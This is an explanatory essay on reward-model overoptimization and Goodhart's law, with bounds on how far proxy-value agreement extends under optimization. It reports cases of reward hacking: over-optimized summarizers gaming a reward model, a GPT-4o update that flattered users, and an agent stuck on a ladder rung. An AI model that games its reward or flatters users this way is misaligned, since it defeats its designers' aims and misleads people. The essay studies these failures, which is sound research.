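# When agreement between a value proxy and true values survives optimization pressure

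## A proxy, a training region and the point an optimizer picks

A value proxy is a function that scores options in place of people's actual values. Nobody can write those values down in full or ask people about every possible option, so designers fit the proxy to a limited set of human judgments and have a machine search for the option that scores highest. The outcome then depends on how well the proxy matches people's values at the option the search selects, which may be nothing like the options people judged.

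Language models provide a well-documented example. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) hired labelers to say which of two summaries of a Reddit post was better. They gathered about 65,000 comparisons and trained a reward model, a network that outputs a single score, to predict the answers. Then they used reinforcement learning to train a second model to write summaries that scored well. The reward model did well on ordinary tests. On news articles, which it had never trained on, the larger version matched labelers' choices 66.5% of the time, while labelers agreed with one another 66.9% of the time.

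To test how far such a score could be relied on, the team optimized against an earlier version of the reward model with varying strength. Under light optimization, labelers liked the summaries better. Under heavier optimization, their preferences diverged from the model's predictions, and eventually the scores became negatively correlated with human preference. For a post by a 28-year-old man who wanted to learn gymnastics, the over-optimized summary began "28yo dude stubbornly postponees start pursuing gymnastics hobby citing logistics reasons", and much the same phrases appeared in summaries about a broken fridge and a rent dispute. Such prose was presumably rare or absent among the summaries the labelers had compared.

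Products have shown similar failures. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update to GPT-4o whose training included a new reward signal from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The model did well in offline evaluations and a trial with a small group of users, but the released version flattered people and validated their doubts and anger. OpenAI began withdrawing it three days after its release. The company blamed a combination of changes and said the ratings had probably contributed. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a milder case. A reward meant to encourage a playful style tended to favour answers that mentioned goblins or gremlins in 76.2% of the datasets the company audited, and training made such mentions more frequent.

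### Terms

The true value function V gives each option its actual worth by the values that matter. The proxy U is the learned or written-down function that a machine optimizes in place of V. The error function D(x) = U(x) − V(x) is positive where the proxy overrates an option.

The training region is the set or distribution of options on which designers fitted U to V or checked it against V. For the summarizer, this is the set of summaries the labelers saw. The feasible set contains every option the optimizer can bring about. For the summarizer, this is every short string of text, including nonsense. The optimizer's point is the feasible option with the highest proxy value. Value loss, or regret, is the highest V of any feasible option minus V at the optimizer's point.

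Optimization pressure is how strongly selection favours options with high proxy value. In best-of-n sampling, a model writes n answers and the system keeps the one with the highest proxy value U, so a larger n means more pressure. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) defines an optimizer more generally, as a rule that takes a starting distribution over options, a target function and a power k, and returns a new distribution. At k = 0 the distribution is unchanged. As k grows, the expected value of the target never falls, and in the limit all the probability concentrates on options whose target value is as close to the maximum as one likes. The Boltzmann optimizer, for example, multiplies each option's starting probability by e^(kU(x)) and rescales the results to sum to one.

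Experimenters often measure pressure by KL divergence, which is how far the optimized distribution has moved from the starting one, measured in nats. For best-of-n it equals log n − (n − 1)/n, or about 5.9 nats at n = 1,000 and 10 nats at n = 60,000. KL divergence is a poor measure for comparing pressure across methods, because Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) found in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* that reinforcement learning produces far more of it than best-of-n does.

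*Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) treats divergence as a budget K. In its model, true rewards are independent normal draws with standard deviation σ, and no policy within the budget can gain more than σ√(2K) in true reward on average. M human comparisons also limit this gain to at most σ√(2 log(1 + 2rM)), where r is the chance that a given response suits a given prompt. Once K exceeds log(1 + 2rM), increasing K no longer raises the upper bound on that gain.

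### One scale for two functions

Subtracting V from U makes sense only if both use the same units, and nothing ensures this at the start. In the standard theory of von Neumann and Morgenstern, preferences among gambles determine a value function only up to a shift and a positive rescaling. V and 3V + 7 rank all gambles the same way, yet the difference between them can be arbitrarily large. For reward models, the shift can also vary from prompt to prompt. The training loss that Stiennon and colleagues used depends only on the difference between the scores of two summaries of the same post, so adding a constant to the scores of all summaries of that post doesn't change the loss.

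Researchers therefore pick a convention. Cross and colleagues let each function run from exactly 0 to exactly 1 over the possible states in one of their models. Gao and colleagues shift each reward model so that the untrained policy averages zero, give the true reward unit variance, and rescale the proxy to fit a validation set. The choice affects D. If designers set the scale by U's maximum over the feasible set, one greatly overrated option compresses the differences among all the others, and U appears to err everywhere. Fitting the scale on the training region avoids this. Shifting U or rescaling it by a positive factor doesn't change which point the optimizer picks, so a bound on value loss may use whichever scale makes the errors smallest.

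### Kinds of agreement

"U agrees with V" can mean several things.

| Kind of agreement | What it measures | Effect of shifting or rescaling U |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform error | Largest absolute value of D over a stated set | Changes it |
| Mean-square error | Average of D² under a distribution | Changes it |
| Disagreement rate | Probability that D exceeds a tolerance in absolute value | Changes it |
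| Correlation | How closely U and V follow a straight-line relation | None |
| Ranking accuracy | Share of pairs that U and V put in the same order | None |

Uniform error is the most demanding measure. If it equals ε on some set, the mean-square error there is at most ε², the disagreement rate at tolerance ε is zero, and U correctly orders every pair whose true values differ by more than 2ε. The converses do not hold, because a large error can be confined to a part of the set too small to noticeably affect an average. Ranking accuracy has the same weakness. If U orders 1,000 options perfectly except that it puts the worst one first, only 999 of the 499,500 pairs are wrong. The optimizer then picks the worst option even though ranking accuracy is 99.8%.

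All the measures except uniform error also depend on a distribution, and this dependence causes much of the practical trouble. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) defines a proxy by its positive correlation with true reward under a base policy, and counts an optimized policy as reward hacking if it earns less true reward than that base policy. A proxy can meet this definition and still lead to reward hacking. In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) found reward hacking where the correlation was significantly positive, and only one of four environments showed a negative correlation.

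The usual measure of a reward model is ranking accuracy, but *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher* (2025) warns that accuracy on benchmark pairs may mislead when the policy being trained produces different outputs. *RewardBench 2* (2025) reports that accuracy on its benchmark strongly predicts how well a reward model does in best-of-n sampling. But *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) reports that the same benchmark predicts poorly which reward model gives the better policy after reinforcement learning, and that accuracy on the training prompts predicts this better. The difference may be because best-of-n sampling stays closer to familiar outputs, though *RewardBench 2* also points to whether the policy and reward model come from the same base model.

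### The basic inequality

Let b be the truly best feasible option and c the optimizer's point, the one chosen for its high U. Since V = U − D at every option,

V(b) − V(c) = [U(b) − D(b)] − [U(c) − D(c)]

= [U(b) − U(c)] + D(c) − D(b).

The bracket in the last line is zero or negative, because c has the highest U of any feasible option. Dropping it can only make the right-hand side larger, so

V(b) − V(c) ≤ D(c) − D(b).

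If the uniform error over the feasible set is ε, then D(c) is at most ε and D(b) is at least −ε, so the value loss is at most 2ε. The factor of two is needed because underrating the better of two options by ε and overrating the worse by ε can reverse their ranking when their true values differ by just under 2ε. If the search stops within δ of the highest U, the bound becomes 2ε + δ.

Some invented numbers for three summaries show the parts at work.

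| Summary | In training region? | V | U | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | Yes | 0.80 | 0.70 | −0.10 |
| Short | Yes | 0.60 | 0.65 | +0.05 |
| Garbled | No | 0.30 | 0.90 | +0.60 |

On the training region the uniform error is 0.10, and an optimizer confined to that region picks the careful summary and loses no value. Once the garbled summary becomes feasible, the optimizer picks it. The value loss is then 0.80 − 0.30 = 0.50, and the bound is 0.60 + 0.10 = 0.70. The difference of 0.20 is the gap in U that the derivation dropped.

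Only D(b) and D(c) matter, however many options there are, so the error at the short summary is irrelevant. V and the feasible set determine b before anyone fits a proxy, so b is not selected for error in U. The optimizer, however, selects c for its high U. Because U = V + D, an option can score highest through high true value or high error, and a search guided by U alone does not distinguish the two. The average of D over the training region is therefore weak evidence about D(c), even when it is decent evidence about the error at a typical option.

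### The optimizer's curse and Goodhart's curse

Smith and Winkler (2006) showed in *The Optimizer's Curse* that a decision maker who picks the option with the highest estimate should expect it to be worth less than estimated, even when the proxy is unbiased for every option. Suppose three options are all worth 0 and each estimate has independent normal noise with standard deviation 1. The highest of the three estimates averages 0.85. With 30 options it averages about 2, according to *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*, which quotes a textbook.

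That disappointment is D(c). It differs from value loss, which is zero here because all the options are equally good. When the true values of the three options are spaced 1 apart, the expected disappointment is 0.54 and the decision maker picks the best option 73% of the time, according to *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* (Smith and Winkler, 2007). (The original paper had put the disappointment at 0.22.) A wrong choice loses at least 1 in true value, so the expected value loss is at least 0.27.

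Noise does more damage when it is larger for some options than for others. *Goodhart's Curse*, an article in the online reference work Arbital, gives an example with ten options. Five are worth $10 each, and the errors in their estimates have a standard deviation of $2. The other five are worth −$20 each, and their errors have a standard deviation of $100. The highest estimate among the good options will be around $12. Each bad option has about a 37% chance of beating that, so about nine times in ten the decision maker picks a bad option and ends up $30 worse off than with a good one.

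Smith and Winkler propose a Bayesian remedy that combines each estimate with a prior, so that noisy estimates shrink the most. If the noise and the prior are the same for every option, this corrects the forecast without changing the choice. If the noise differs between options, it can also improve the choice, provided the prior and the assumed noise levels are about right. Arbital points out that a wide search will tend to find options that exploit any remaining errors in the prior or the noise levels.

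Goodhart's curse is Eliezer Yudkowsky's name for the same effect when U stands in for human values: optimizing U tends to select places where U exceeds V. This can happen even when the errors aren't random. A trained reward model is a fixed function, and a larger feasible set contains more places where it may be too high. Scott Garrabrant observed that if U and V are positively correlated normal variables, picking the highest U is still the best way to get a high V, so whether optimizing U does harm depends a good deal on the tails of the error. Arbital leaves the exact conditions for the curse as an open question.

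### Four variants of Goodhart's law

Goodhart's law is the adage that a measure stops being a good one when people make it a target. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, distinguish four mechanisms behind it:

- Regressional: selecting for high U also selects for the noise that separates U from V.
- Extremal: selection moves into a region where the relation between U and V that held in ordinary cases breaks down.
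- Causal: someone intervenes to raise U in a way that does not raise V.
- Adversarial: another agent, with goals of its own, exploits the fact that someone is selecting on U.

The extremal variant is the main concern here because D is small on the training region and large at the optimizer's point. Manheim and Garrabrant describe two ways it can arise. A fitted model may be too simple, like a low-degree polynomial whose missing terms are negligible on the data and large beyond them. Or the relation itself may change, as when a wind gauge reads too low above the speed it was built for. Gao and colleagues expect that the extremal variant mostly explains why true reward eventually falls in their experiments. They suggest, for example, that longer answers may be better throughout the training data, so that the reward model learns to favour length, but stop being better at lengths the data never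 reached.

### The question in exact form

The basic inequality implies that the value loss is at most 2ε if |D| is at most ε at every feasible option. Checks on a learned proxy usually don't establish such a bound. They cover the training region, which may not contain the point the optimizer picks, and they tend to measure average error, while the inequality depends on the error at particular options.

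Suppose that D is small on a training region T, in one of the senses in the table of agreement, and that c maximizes U over a feasible set F that extends beyond T. What further assumption about V, U, F or the optimizer lets us compute, from the error on T, a number B such that D(c) ≤ B? A bound on value loss also needs a lower bound on D(b), but only c depends on the errors in U.

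## Why agreement on almost every state guarantees nothing by itself

Widening the training region does not by itself guarantee the bound B, even if designers check U against V across the whole feasible set and find the two equal almost everywhere. Cross and colleagues prove this by granting the designers a better test than any real one, a guaranteed low disagreement rate over all states of the world. They show that a proxy can pass this test and still rate the worst state highest.

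### What counts as a catastrophe

An optimizer with power k that starts from distribution p and targets U produces a distribution over states, Ω_k(U, p). As k grows, this distribution concentrates on states where U is close to its maximum.

Now take a number η that is at least the lowest value of V and less than the highest. Cross and colleagues call the proxy U η-catastrophic for V if, for every optimizer Ω and every starting distribution p that covers all the states,

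lim sup (k → ∞) E[V(x)] ≤ η, with x drawn from Ω_k(U, p).

Enough optimization pressure on U pushes average true value down to η, or arbitrarily close to it, and keeps it from recovering. In the limit, the value loss is at least the difference between the maximum of V and η. If η is the lowest value of V, U is catastrophic.

The definition of "catastrophic" is demanding because it covers every optimizer. Suppose U ranks the best and worst states as tied for first. Some optimizers would settle on the best state and others on the worst, so U is not catastrophic, although nobody should want to deploy it.

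### Finitely many states

Suppose the world has N states and values run from 0, the worst imaginable outcome, to 1, the best. The test guarantees that U differs from V on at most a fraction β of the states. If V is not constant and is below 1 everywhere, a catastrophic proxy can pass the test exactly when β ≥ 1/N. When β is below 1/N, the test allows no disagreement, so U equals V. When β is at least 1/N, we can build a catastrophic proxy by copying V everywhere except at one of the worst states and setting U = 1 there.

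Cross and colleagues illustrate this with a railway junction where an agent controls two switches as two trains approach. Turning slows a train down, and if both trains turn, they crash.

| Setting of the switches | V | U | D |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both trains go straight | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 |
| Only train 2 turns | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0 |
| Only train 1 turns | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0 |
| Both trains turn and crash | 0.0 | 1.0 | +1.0 |

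The proxy is exactly right about three of the four settings, and the optimizer picks the crash. The number of settings doubles with each added switch, so 20 switches give 1,048,576 settings, and a single wrong one is still enough to cause this failure. Random checks would be a poor way to find it, because testers who never repeat a setting must check 95% of all settings to have a 95% chance of finding the bad one.

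Agreement gives more protection when people regard some states as perfect. If K states have V = 1 and V takes at least three different values, a catastrophic proxy can pass only when β ≥ (K + 1)/N. No score can exceed 1, so any perfect state that U scores correctly has the highest proxy score, possibly tied with others, and some optimizer will end up there. A catastrophic proxy must therefore score all K perfect states too low. It must also be wrong about at least one more state, to raise a worst state above the middling ones. If half of all states were perfect, the proxy would have to be wrong about more than half of all states.

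But that protection depends on U being capped at 1. If U can exceed V's maximum, as a reward model's unbounded score can, one large error at a worst state is again enough to make optimization fail, no matter how many perfect states there are.

### The thin spike

With a continuum of states, there is no smallest error rate that a test could rule out. Cross and colleagues take the states to be the points of the cube [0, 1]ⁿ and require U and V to be continuous and to range from exactly 0 to exactly 1. Their test draws states from a sampling distribution that has a density, and passing it guarantees that U and V differ by more than a tolerance α with probability less than β. For every V and all α and β between 0 and 1, however small, some catastrophic proxy passes the test.

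The proof builds one:

1. Trim the extremes of V so that its values lie between λ and 1 − λ, where λ is the smaller of α/2 and 1/4. This changes V by less than the tolerance.
2. Choose a worst state b, where V(b) = 0. Inside a ball of radius δ around b, replace the trimmed function with a cone that rises to 1 at b.
3. Add a similar cone that falls to 0 at some other state, so that U still covers the full range from 0 to 1.
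4. Shrink δ until the probability of drawing a state in either ball is below β.

U and V now differ by more than α only inside the two balls, so U meets the agreement condition. But U has its unique maximum at b, the worst state, so every optimizer eventually concentrates its probability around b.

A one-dimensional case with invented numbers shows how good such a proxy can look. Let V(x) = x on the interval from 0 to 1, with uniform sampling, α = 0.02 and β = 0.001. Put the upward spike at 0 and the downward one at 0.5, with δ = 0.0003. The spikes cover 0.09% of the interval, and everywhere else the error is at most 0.01. The correlation between U and V is about 0.999. A Boltzmann optimizer that starts from the uniform distribution then gives these results:

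| Power k | Probability on the upward spike | Average true value |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.03% | 0.50 |
| 100 | 0.04% | 0.99 |
| 500 | 0.7% | 0.99 |
| 1,000 | 38% | 0.62 |
| 1,500 | 98% | 0.02 |

Up to k = 500, optimization works about as well as possible, and a trial run at that power would give designers little reason to worry. Making the spike thinner doesn't help much. At δ = 10⁻¹⁰, a million random checks would have only a 0.03% chance of landing in either spike. The upward spike is then three million times thinner than the first, but the optimizer needs only about two and a half times as much power to put half its probability there (k near 2,600 rather than 1,050).

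The theorem requires the sampling distribution to have a density. If V has a unique worst state and the testers always check that state, no proxy that passes can be totally catastrophic. But Cross and colleagues point out that a spike in the proxy right next to that state can still pull true value down to any η above zero, so the check helps only slightly.

This argument applies even when the optimizer stays inside the training region. The proxy can fail even if the sampling distribution covers every feasible state, because a low disagreement rate doesn't show where the remaining errors are.

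### Whether training would find such a proxy

These theorems prove that bad proxies exist but don't give the probability that training will produce one, as Cross and colleagues acknowledge. They call the spiked function "not particularly natural" and expect that, under a strict test, the most natural proxies will be well aligned with human values. Constructing the spiked function requires locating the worst state in the world and building a cone on it, and nobody trains a reward model that way.

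Estimating the probability of catastrophe requires a prior, a distribution over the proxies that training might produce. A simplicity prior is an obvious candidate, since some evidence suggests that machine learning favours simple functions. This prior is defined using a universal machine, one that can run any program, with random bits as its input. A function's probability is the chance that the machine outputs it, roughly 2^(−L), where L is the length in bits of the function's shortest program. A spiked copy of V takes longer to describe than V, so one might expect it to be rare.

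But program length depends on the machine. A follow-up post, *the probability of an event under a simplicity prior*, constructs a universal machine that reserves its shortest programs for one catastrophic proxy. For example, the machine could output that proxy unless the program begins with ten 1s, in which case it runs the rest of the program normally. It can still compute everything that any other machine can, but the catastrophic proxy now has a probability of at least 1 − 2⁻¹⁰, or about 99.9%. If the short programs are reserved for a good proxy instead, the probability of catastrophe is at most 2⁻¹⁰.

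This dependence on the machine does less harm in pure prediction. Changing the machine changes the length of any shortest program by at most a constant. Leike and Hutter (2015) explain in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* that a predictor of a computable sequence of 0s and 1s therefore makes at most a fixed number of extra mistakes, and enough data makes up for a bad choice of machine.

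"Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality" shows that a bad prior can permanently mislead AIXI, a theoretical agent that maximizes expected reward under a universal prior. The paper constructs a prior that gives a large weight to a world in which any departure from a chosen policy brings zero reward forever. AIXI then follows that policy as long as the policy's expected reward stays above a small threshold, so it never gets evidence that departing is safe. A learned proxy U has a similar problem. Data corrects U only at the points it covers, and the learner's inductive biases determine U everywhere else, which may include the point the optimizer chooses.

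A machine with a catastrophic proxy wired into its shortest programs is at least as contrived as the spike, so the argument is not evidence that catastrophe is likely. It does mean that "training prefers simple functions" is not reassuring until someone specifies which functions a given training process treats as simple. *the probability of an event under a simplicity prior* suggests looking for a machine whose biases match those of a real training process, and acknowledges that this is difficult. A commenter on the post doubted that a simplicity prior suits learned values at all, because a function fitted to massive data may be about as complex as the data. How often real training goes wrong in this way is partly an empirical question.

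### Bounding the largest error instead

A bound on uniform error would exclude the spike. Under the convention that U and V both have a maximum of exactly 1, the value loss even has a simple formula. The best state b has V(b) = 1 and the optimizer's point c has U(c) = 1, so

V(b) − V(c) = 1 − V(c) = U(c) − V(c) = D(c).

If |D| is at most ε everywhere, the value loss is at most ε, and U cannot be η-catastrophic for any η below 1 − ε. (The general bound is 2ε because the two maxima can differ, which this convention rules out.) In the spike example, D(c) = 1, the largest possible error.

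Such a bound is hard to enforce because it must hold at every state. Changing U in one tiny neighbourhood can raise the uniform error from 0.01 to 1 while hardly affecting any average. A finite number of checks measures the error at the points checked but, without further assumptions, doesn't limit it between them. In the example, U climbs from 0.01 to 1 over a distance of 0.0003, a slope of 3,300 where V has a slope of 1. A limit on how steeply U may change would have ruled this out.

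### Small errors over many steps

Even a uniform bound can turn out weak when the options are long courses of action. Suppose an agent earns a reward r(s) in each state s it visits, and the designers give it a proxy reward that is within ε of r at every state. The options are now policies, rules for choosing actions. V(π) is the expected total of true rewards under policy π, with the reward t steps ahead multiplied by γᵗ for some discount factor γ below 1, and U(π) is the same total for the proxy reward. The error at each step is at most ε, so

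|D(π)| ≤ ε + γε + γ²ε + … = ε/(1 − γ).

By the basic inequality, the policy that maximizes U has a value loss of at most 2ε/(1 − γ). *Successor Features for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning* (Barreto, Dabney and colleagues, 2016) proves the same bound. With ε = 0.01, the bound is 2 when γ = 0.99 and 20 when γ = 0.999.

If a proxy reward is within 0.01 of the true reward in every state and γ = 0.99, an agent that optimizes the proxy can lose at most 2 in discounted true reward, and it can lose nearly that much. Suppose its first action commits it forever to one of two states. The first has a true reward of 0.0199 per step and a proxy reward of 0.0099. The second has a true reward of 0 and a proxy reward of 0.01. The agent chooses the second because its proxy reward is higher, and it loses 1.99.

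Errors about how the world works also accumulate. *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma* (Lobel and Parr, 2024) considers an agent that plans with an imperfect model of what its actions lead to, and gives an exact formula for the worst-case error in the model's estimate of a policy's value. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1, γ = 0.99, and the model misplaces 1% of the probability at each step. A policy's value is then at most 100, and the model's estimate of it can be off by almost 50 even if the model's rewards are perfectly accurate.

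For reward errors alone, the bound 2ε/(1 − γ) can be large relative to what an agent could actually earn, even when ε is small. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the bound is a fraction 2ε of the largest possible total, but the agent may be unable to get near that total. If high rewards are rare, an error that is small compared with the highest reward can exceed the most the agent could earn per step on average.

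### An error at a single stepping stone

Van Roy (2025) gives a three-state example in *Reward Learning*, a set of Stanford lecture notes. In the common state, where the true reward is 0, an agent that tries to move succeeds with a small probability q per step. Success takes it to the instrumental goal, where the true reward is −1. From there it can stay or move on to the terminal goal, which has a large true reward M, and then it returns to the common state. The proxy reward equals the true reward except at the instrumental goal, where the proxy is M/20.

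If M = 100 and q = 0.01, an agent that always moves spends an average of 100 steps in the common state, then one step at each goal.

| State | True reward | Proxy reward | Share of time if the agent always moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common state | 0 | 0 | 98% |
| Instrumental goal | −1 | 5 | 1% |
| Terminal goal | 100 | 100 | 1% |

Always moving is the best policy. It earns a true reward of 99 every 102 steps, or 0.97 per step, and its proxy reward averages 1.03. The proxy equals the true reward in 99% of the states this policy visits. But an agent that reaches the instrumental goal and stays there collects a proxy reward of 5 per step, so the optimizer chooses that policy. Its true reward is −1 per step, the lowest average any policy can have.

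The reward error at the instrumental goal is 6, which is small next to 100 but about six times what the best policy earns per step. The agent also incurs this error at every step, whereas the best policy incurs it once in 102 steps. The effect requires q to be small. A condition derived in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) implies that the agent gets stuck when q is below 1/19. At q = 1/15, the value in the lecture's diagram, moving on would still bring more proxy reward than staying.

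Marklund and colleagues argue that reward learning tends to produce errors of this kind. A person comparing two short clips of behaviour will often prefer the one that ends closer to the goal, and standard methods then assign reward to being close to the goal. Suppose the proxy in the three-state world mixes true reward with a state's long-run value, with a weight of at least w on long-run value. They prove that the agent gets stuck whenever q < w/3 and M > 9/w². For a weight of 10%, this means q below 1/30 and M above 900.

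In the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge*, the player has to get past a ladder to fetch a key. In one experiment, an agent trained on a learned reward function climbed to the top rung and stayed there indefinitely.

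## Smoothness: how far agreement carries beyond the data

The spiked proxy that Cross and colleagues construct can pass any test of average agreement because nothing limits how steeply it may rise. A smoothness assumption limits how quickly the error function D can change. A small error at one option then implies a fairly small error at its neighbours, so agreement extends some way beyond the training region.

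The smoothness assumption has to apply to D = U − V. Designers can make U as smooth as they like, but if V drops sharply somewhere outside the training region, D rises sharply there. They see V only through judgments of particular options. The bounds below therefore depend partly on a claim about human values that designers can't establish by inspecting the proxy.

### A limit on steepness

A function has Lipschitz constant L if its values at any two options differ by at most L times the distance between them. Suppose U has constant L_U, V has constant L_V, and |D| is at most ε on the training region T. For any option x, let t be the nearest option in T. Then

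|D(x)| ≤ |D(t)| + |U(x) − U(t)| + |V(x) − V(t)|

≤ ε + (L_U + L_V) × distance from x to T.

The worst case occurs when U climbs as fast as it can while V falls as fast as it can. Putting this into the basic inequality, with b the truly best option and c the optimizer's point, gives

value loss ≤ 2ε + (L_U + L_V) × (distance from b to T + distance from c to T).

With ε = 0.01 and both constants equal to 1, the error is at most 0.21 at a distance of 0.1 from the data. At a distance of 0.5, the bound is 1.01, which is uninformative if values run from 0 to 1.

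A Lipschitz constant also can't justify choosing an option outside the data. Suppose designers know V exactly on T and know L_V, and nothing else. Then V(x) is at least V(t) − L_V × distance(x, t) for every t in T, and the highest of these lower limits is the most they can guarantee for x. This guarantee never exceeds the highest V in T, so an optimizer that maximized guaranteed value would pick the best option people had already judged.

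But if we know the direction in which V improves, we can guarantee a gain from a short enough step beyond the data. Suppose V has slope g in that direction at the edge of the data, and the slope changes by at most M per unit of distance. A step of length h then gains at least gh − Mh²/2, and that bound is largest at h = g/M. With g = 1 and M = 2, a step of 0.5 gains at least 0.25.

Statisticians have similarly proposed using bounds instead of a single estimate. Data do not determine a function outside the range they cover, so *Extrapolation-Aware Nonparametric Statistical Inference* (2024) estimates an upper and a lower bound, which coincide where there are data and can differ elsewhere.

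The error limit need not grow linearly. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) assumes only that the proxy's error on a policy is at most some non-decreasing function of the policy's distance from a baseline policy. Within a given distance, the proxy can then overestimate a policy's value by at most the function's value at that distance. The paper notes that the actual overestimate may be smaller, since policies far from the baseline may happen to avoid the regions where the proxy errs. It leaves establishing such a function for a real evaluator as a separate empirical problem.

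A valid Lipschitz bound can also be very loose. *On Training in Imagination* (2026) tests one for agents that estimate a policy's total reward inside a learned model of their environment. The bound combines the model's errors per step with the Lipschitz constants of the environment, the reward and the policy. It held in all 525 test cases, but at the median it was about 29 times the actual error on one benchmark and 286 times on the other. It was this loose even though the experimenters could calculate the constants from the equations, which nobody can do for L_V.

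### How wide a spike must be

A Lipschitz constant forces every spike to have some width. Let the options be the points of the cube [0, 1]ⁿ, with distance measured by the max norm, the largest difference in any single coordinate. Suppose U and V each have a Lipschitz constant of 5, so D has a constant of at most 10. If D = 1 at some option s, then D is at least 1 − 10r at distance r from s, so it exceeds 0.1 whenever r < 0.09.

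In the max norm, the options within 0.09 of s form a cube of side 0.18. If s is in a corner of the space, only a cube of side 0.09 lies inside the space. Under uniform sampling, U and V therefore disagree by more than 0.1 with probability at least 0.09ⁿ. Any test that guarantees a lower disagreement rate rules out the spike.

| Dimensions | Disagreement rate that excludes the spike | Random checks needed for 95% confidence, if all pass |
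|---|---|---|
| 1 | below 0.09 | 32 |
| 2 | below 0.0081 | 369 |
| 10 | below 3 × 10⁻¹¹ | 9 × 10¹⁰ |
| 100 | below 3 × 10⁻¹⁰⁵ | 10¹⁰⁵ |

With the smoothness assumption, an afternoon of checking is enough for a guarantee in one dimension, but the assumption is useless in practice in a hundred dimensions. Arranging the checks in a regular grid helps, but six along each side still means 6¹⁰⁰ checks in total, or about 10⁷⁸.

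*Approximation of Functions* (2026) traces the name "curse of dimensionality" for this problem to Richard Bellman in 1957. A problem suffers from it when the number of samples needed to guarantee a given accuracy grows exponentially with the dimension. A constant of 5 may also be too low for U, since adversarial inputs (inputs changed slightly to flip a network's answer) are evidence that trained networks can be far steeper.

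### Choosing the distance

A Lipschitz constant depends on how the distance between options is defined. Measuring every distance in units a tenth as long divides the constant by ten and leaves the bound unchanged, but changing which options count as neighbours can change the bound.

An instruction to a nurse to give 10 mg of a drug differs by one character from an instruction to give 100 mg, but the two can differ greatly in value, so L_V must be very large if distance counts edits to the text. A distance based on the effects of following each instruction would put them far apart and allow a smaller constant, but someone would have to know those effects. In the extreme case, designers could define the distance between x and y as |V(x) − V(y)|. V would then have a Lipschitz constant of 1 by definition, but computing the distance would require already having V.

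If distance is measured in the proxy network's internal representation, the list of numbers from which it computes its score, U may well be smooth, but V need not be a function of those numbers. Suppose the network represents two options identically, but one is worth 0.9 and the other 0.1. The distance between them is zero, so no finite L_V exists. U gives both the same score, so it must be wrong by at least 0.4 about one of them. Using this distance to check how far a new option lies from the training data would miss this kind of error.

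The choice matters even among standard distances. If designers assume the same constants of 5 for straight-line distance, the assumption is weaker, because straight-line distance is never shorter than the max norm. In a hundred dimensions, a spike of height 1 could then fill as little as 10⁻¹⁷⁴ of the cube, compared with 10⁻¹⁰⁵ under the max norm.

### Infinitely differentiable functions

One might expect more from functions with derivatives of every order, since they have no corners or jumps in any derivative. But the function

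B(x) = exp(−1/(x − 1)) for x above 1, and B(x) = 0 otherwise,

has derivatives of every order at every point, including x = 1. Each derivative to the right of 1 is exp(−1/(x − 1)) times a polynomial in 1/(x − 1), and the exponential shrinks faster than any such polynomial grows as x approaches 1. All the derivatives therefore reach zero there and join up with the flat part.

Let U = V + K·B for any number K. The proxy is exactly right at every x up to 1, and at x = 1.5 it is too high by about 0.135K. Since K can be anything, perfect agreement on the training region does not limit the error outside it. Yomdin (2013), in *Remez-Type Inequality for Smooth Functions*, notes more generally that a smooth function can be zero on any given closed set and nonzero everywhere else.

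Limits on the size of the derivatives bring a bound back. Marbach (2026), in *Time-iteration methods for controllability*, gives a short proof of one for functions on the interval [0, 1]. Let T be any part of the interval with total length m, possibly in scattered pieces. If D has n + 1 continuous derivatives, then

max |D| ≤ (8e/m)ⁿ × (max |D| on T) + (max |D⁽ⁿ⁺¹⁾|)/(n + 1)!

where e ≈ 2.718 and D⁽ⁿ⁺¹⁾ is the derivative of order n + 1. The proof has three steps:

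1. Choose n + 1 points in T that are at least m/(2(n + 1)) apart.
2. Draw the polynomial of degree n that equals D at those points. Because D is small there and the points are well separated, the polynomial can't exceed (8e/m)ⁿ times the largest error on T.
3. Apply the standard remainder formula for such polynomials, which limits the gap between D and the polynomial to the last term.

At n = 0 this is the Lipschitz bound with the distance replaced by its largest possible value. A higher n replaces the limit on the slope with a limit on a higher derivative, but magnifies the error on T. Suppose T covers half the interval, the error on T is at most one millionth, and no derivative of D exceeds 1.

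| n | Magnified error from T | Remainder | Bound on the error anywhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.000001 | 1 | 1.0 |
| 1 | 0.00004 | 0.5 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.002 | 0.17 | 0.17 |
| 3 | 0.08 | 0.04 | 0.12 |
| 4 | 3.6 | 0.008 | 3.6 |

The best guarantee is 0.12, which comes from agreement to one part in a million on half of all options. Marbach's constants are not the best possible, so the true guarantee is somewhat better. But in d dimensions, the factor 8e/m becomes 8ed/m. If T covers half the range of each of ten coordinates, it fills only about a thousandth of the cube, and even at n = 1 the inequality multiplies the error on T by more than 200,000.

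The Denjoy–Carleman theorem, which Rainer (2026) uses in *Effective Quasianalytic Remez Inequalities on Tame Sets*, gives the exact limit on how fast derivatives can grow before agreement at a point no longer guarantees agreement elsewhere. Let μ₁ ≤ μ₂ ≤ … be positive numbers with μⱼ ≥ j, and consider functions whose j-th derivative is at most Cρʲμ₁μ₂…μⱼ in absolute value, for some constants C and ρ. The derivatives of such a function at a single point determine it everywhere exactly when the sum of 1/μⱼ is infinite. The choice μⱼ = j meets this condition. The derivatives of B grow roughly as if μⱼ = j², and the sum of 1/j² is finite, so B can become nonzero even though its value and all its derivatives at x = 1 are zero.

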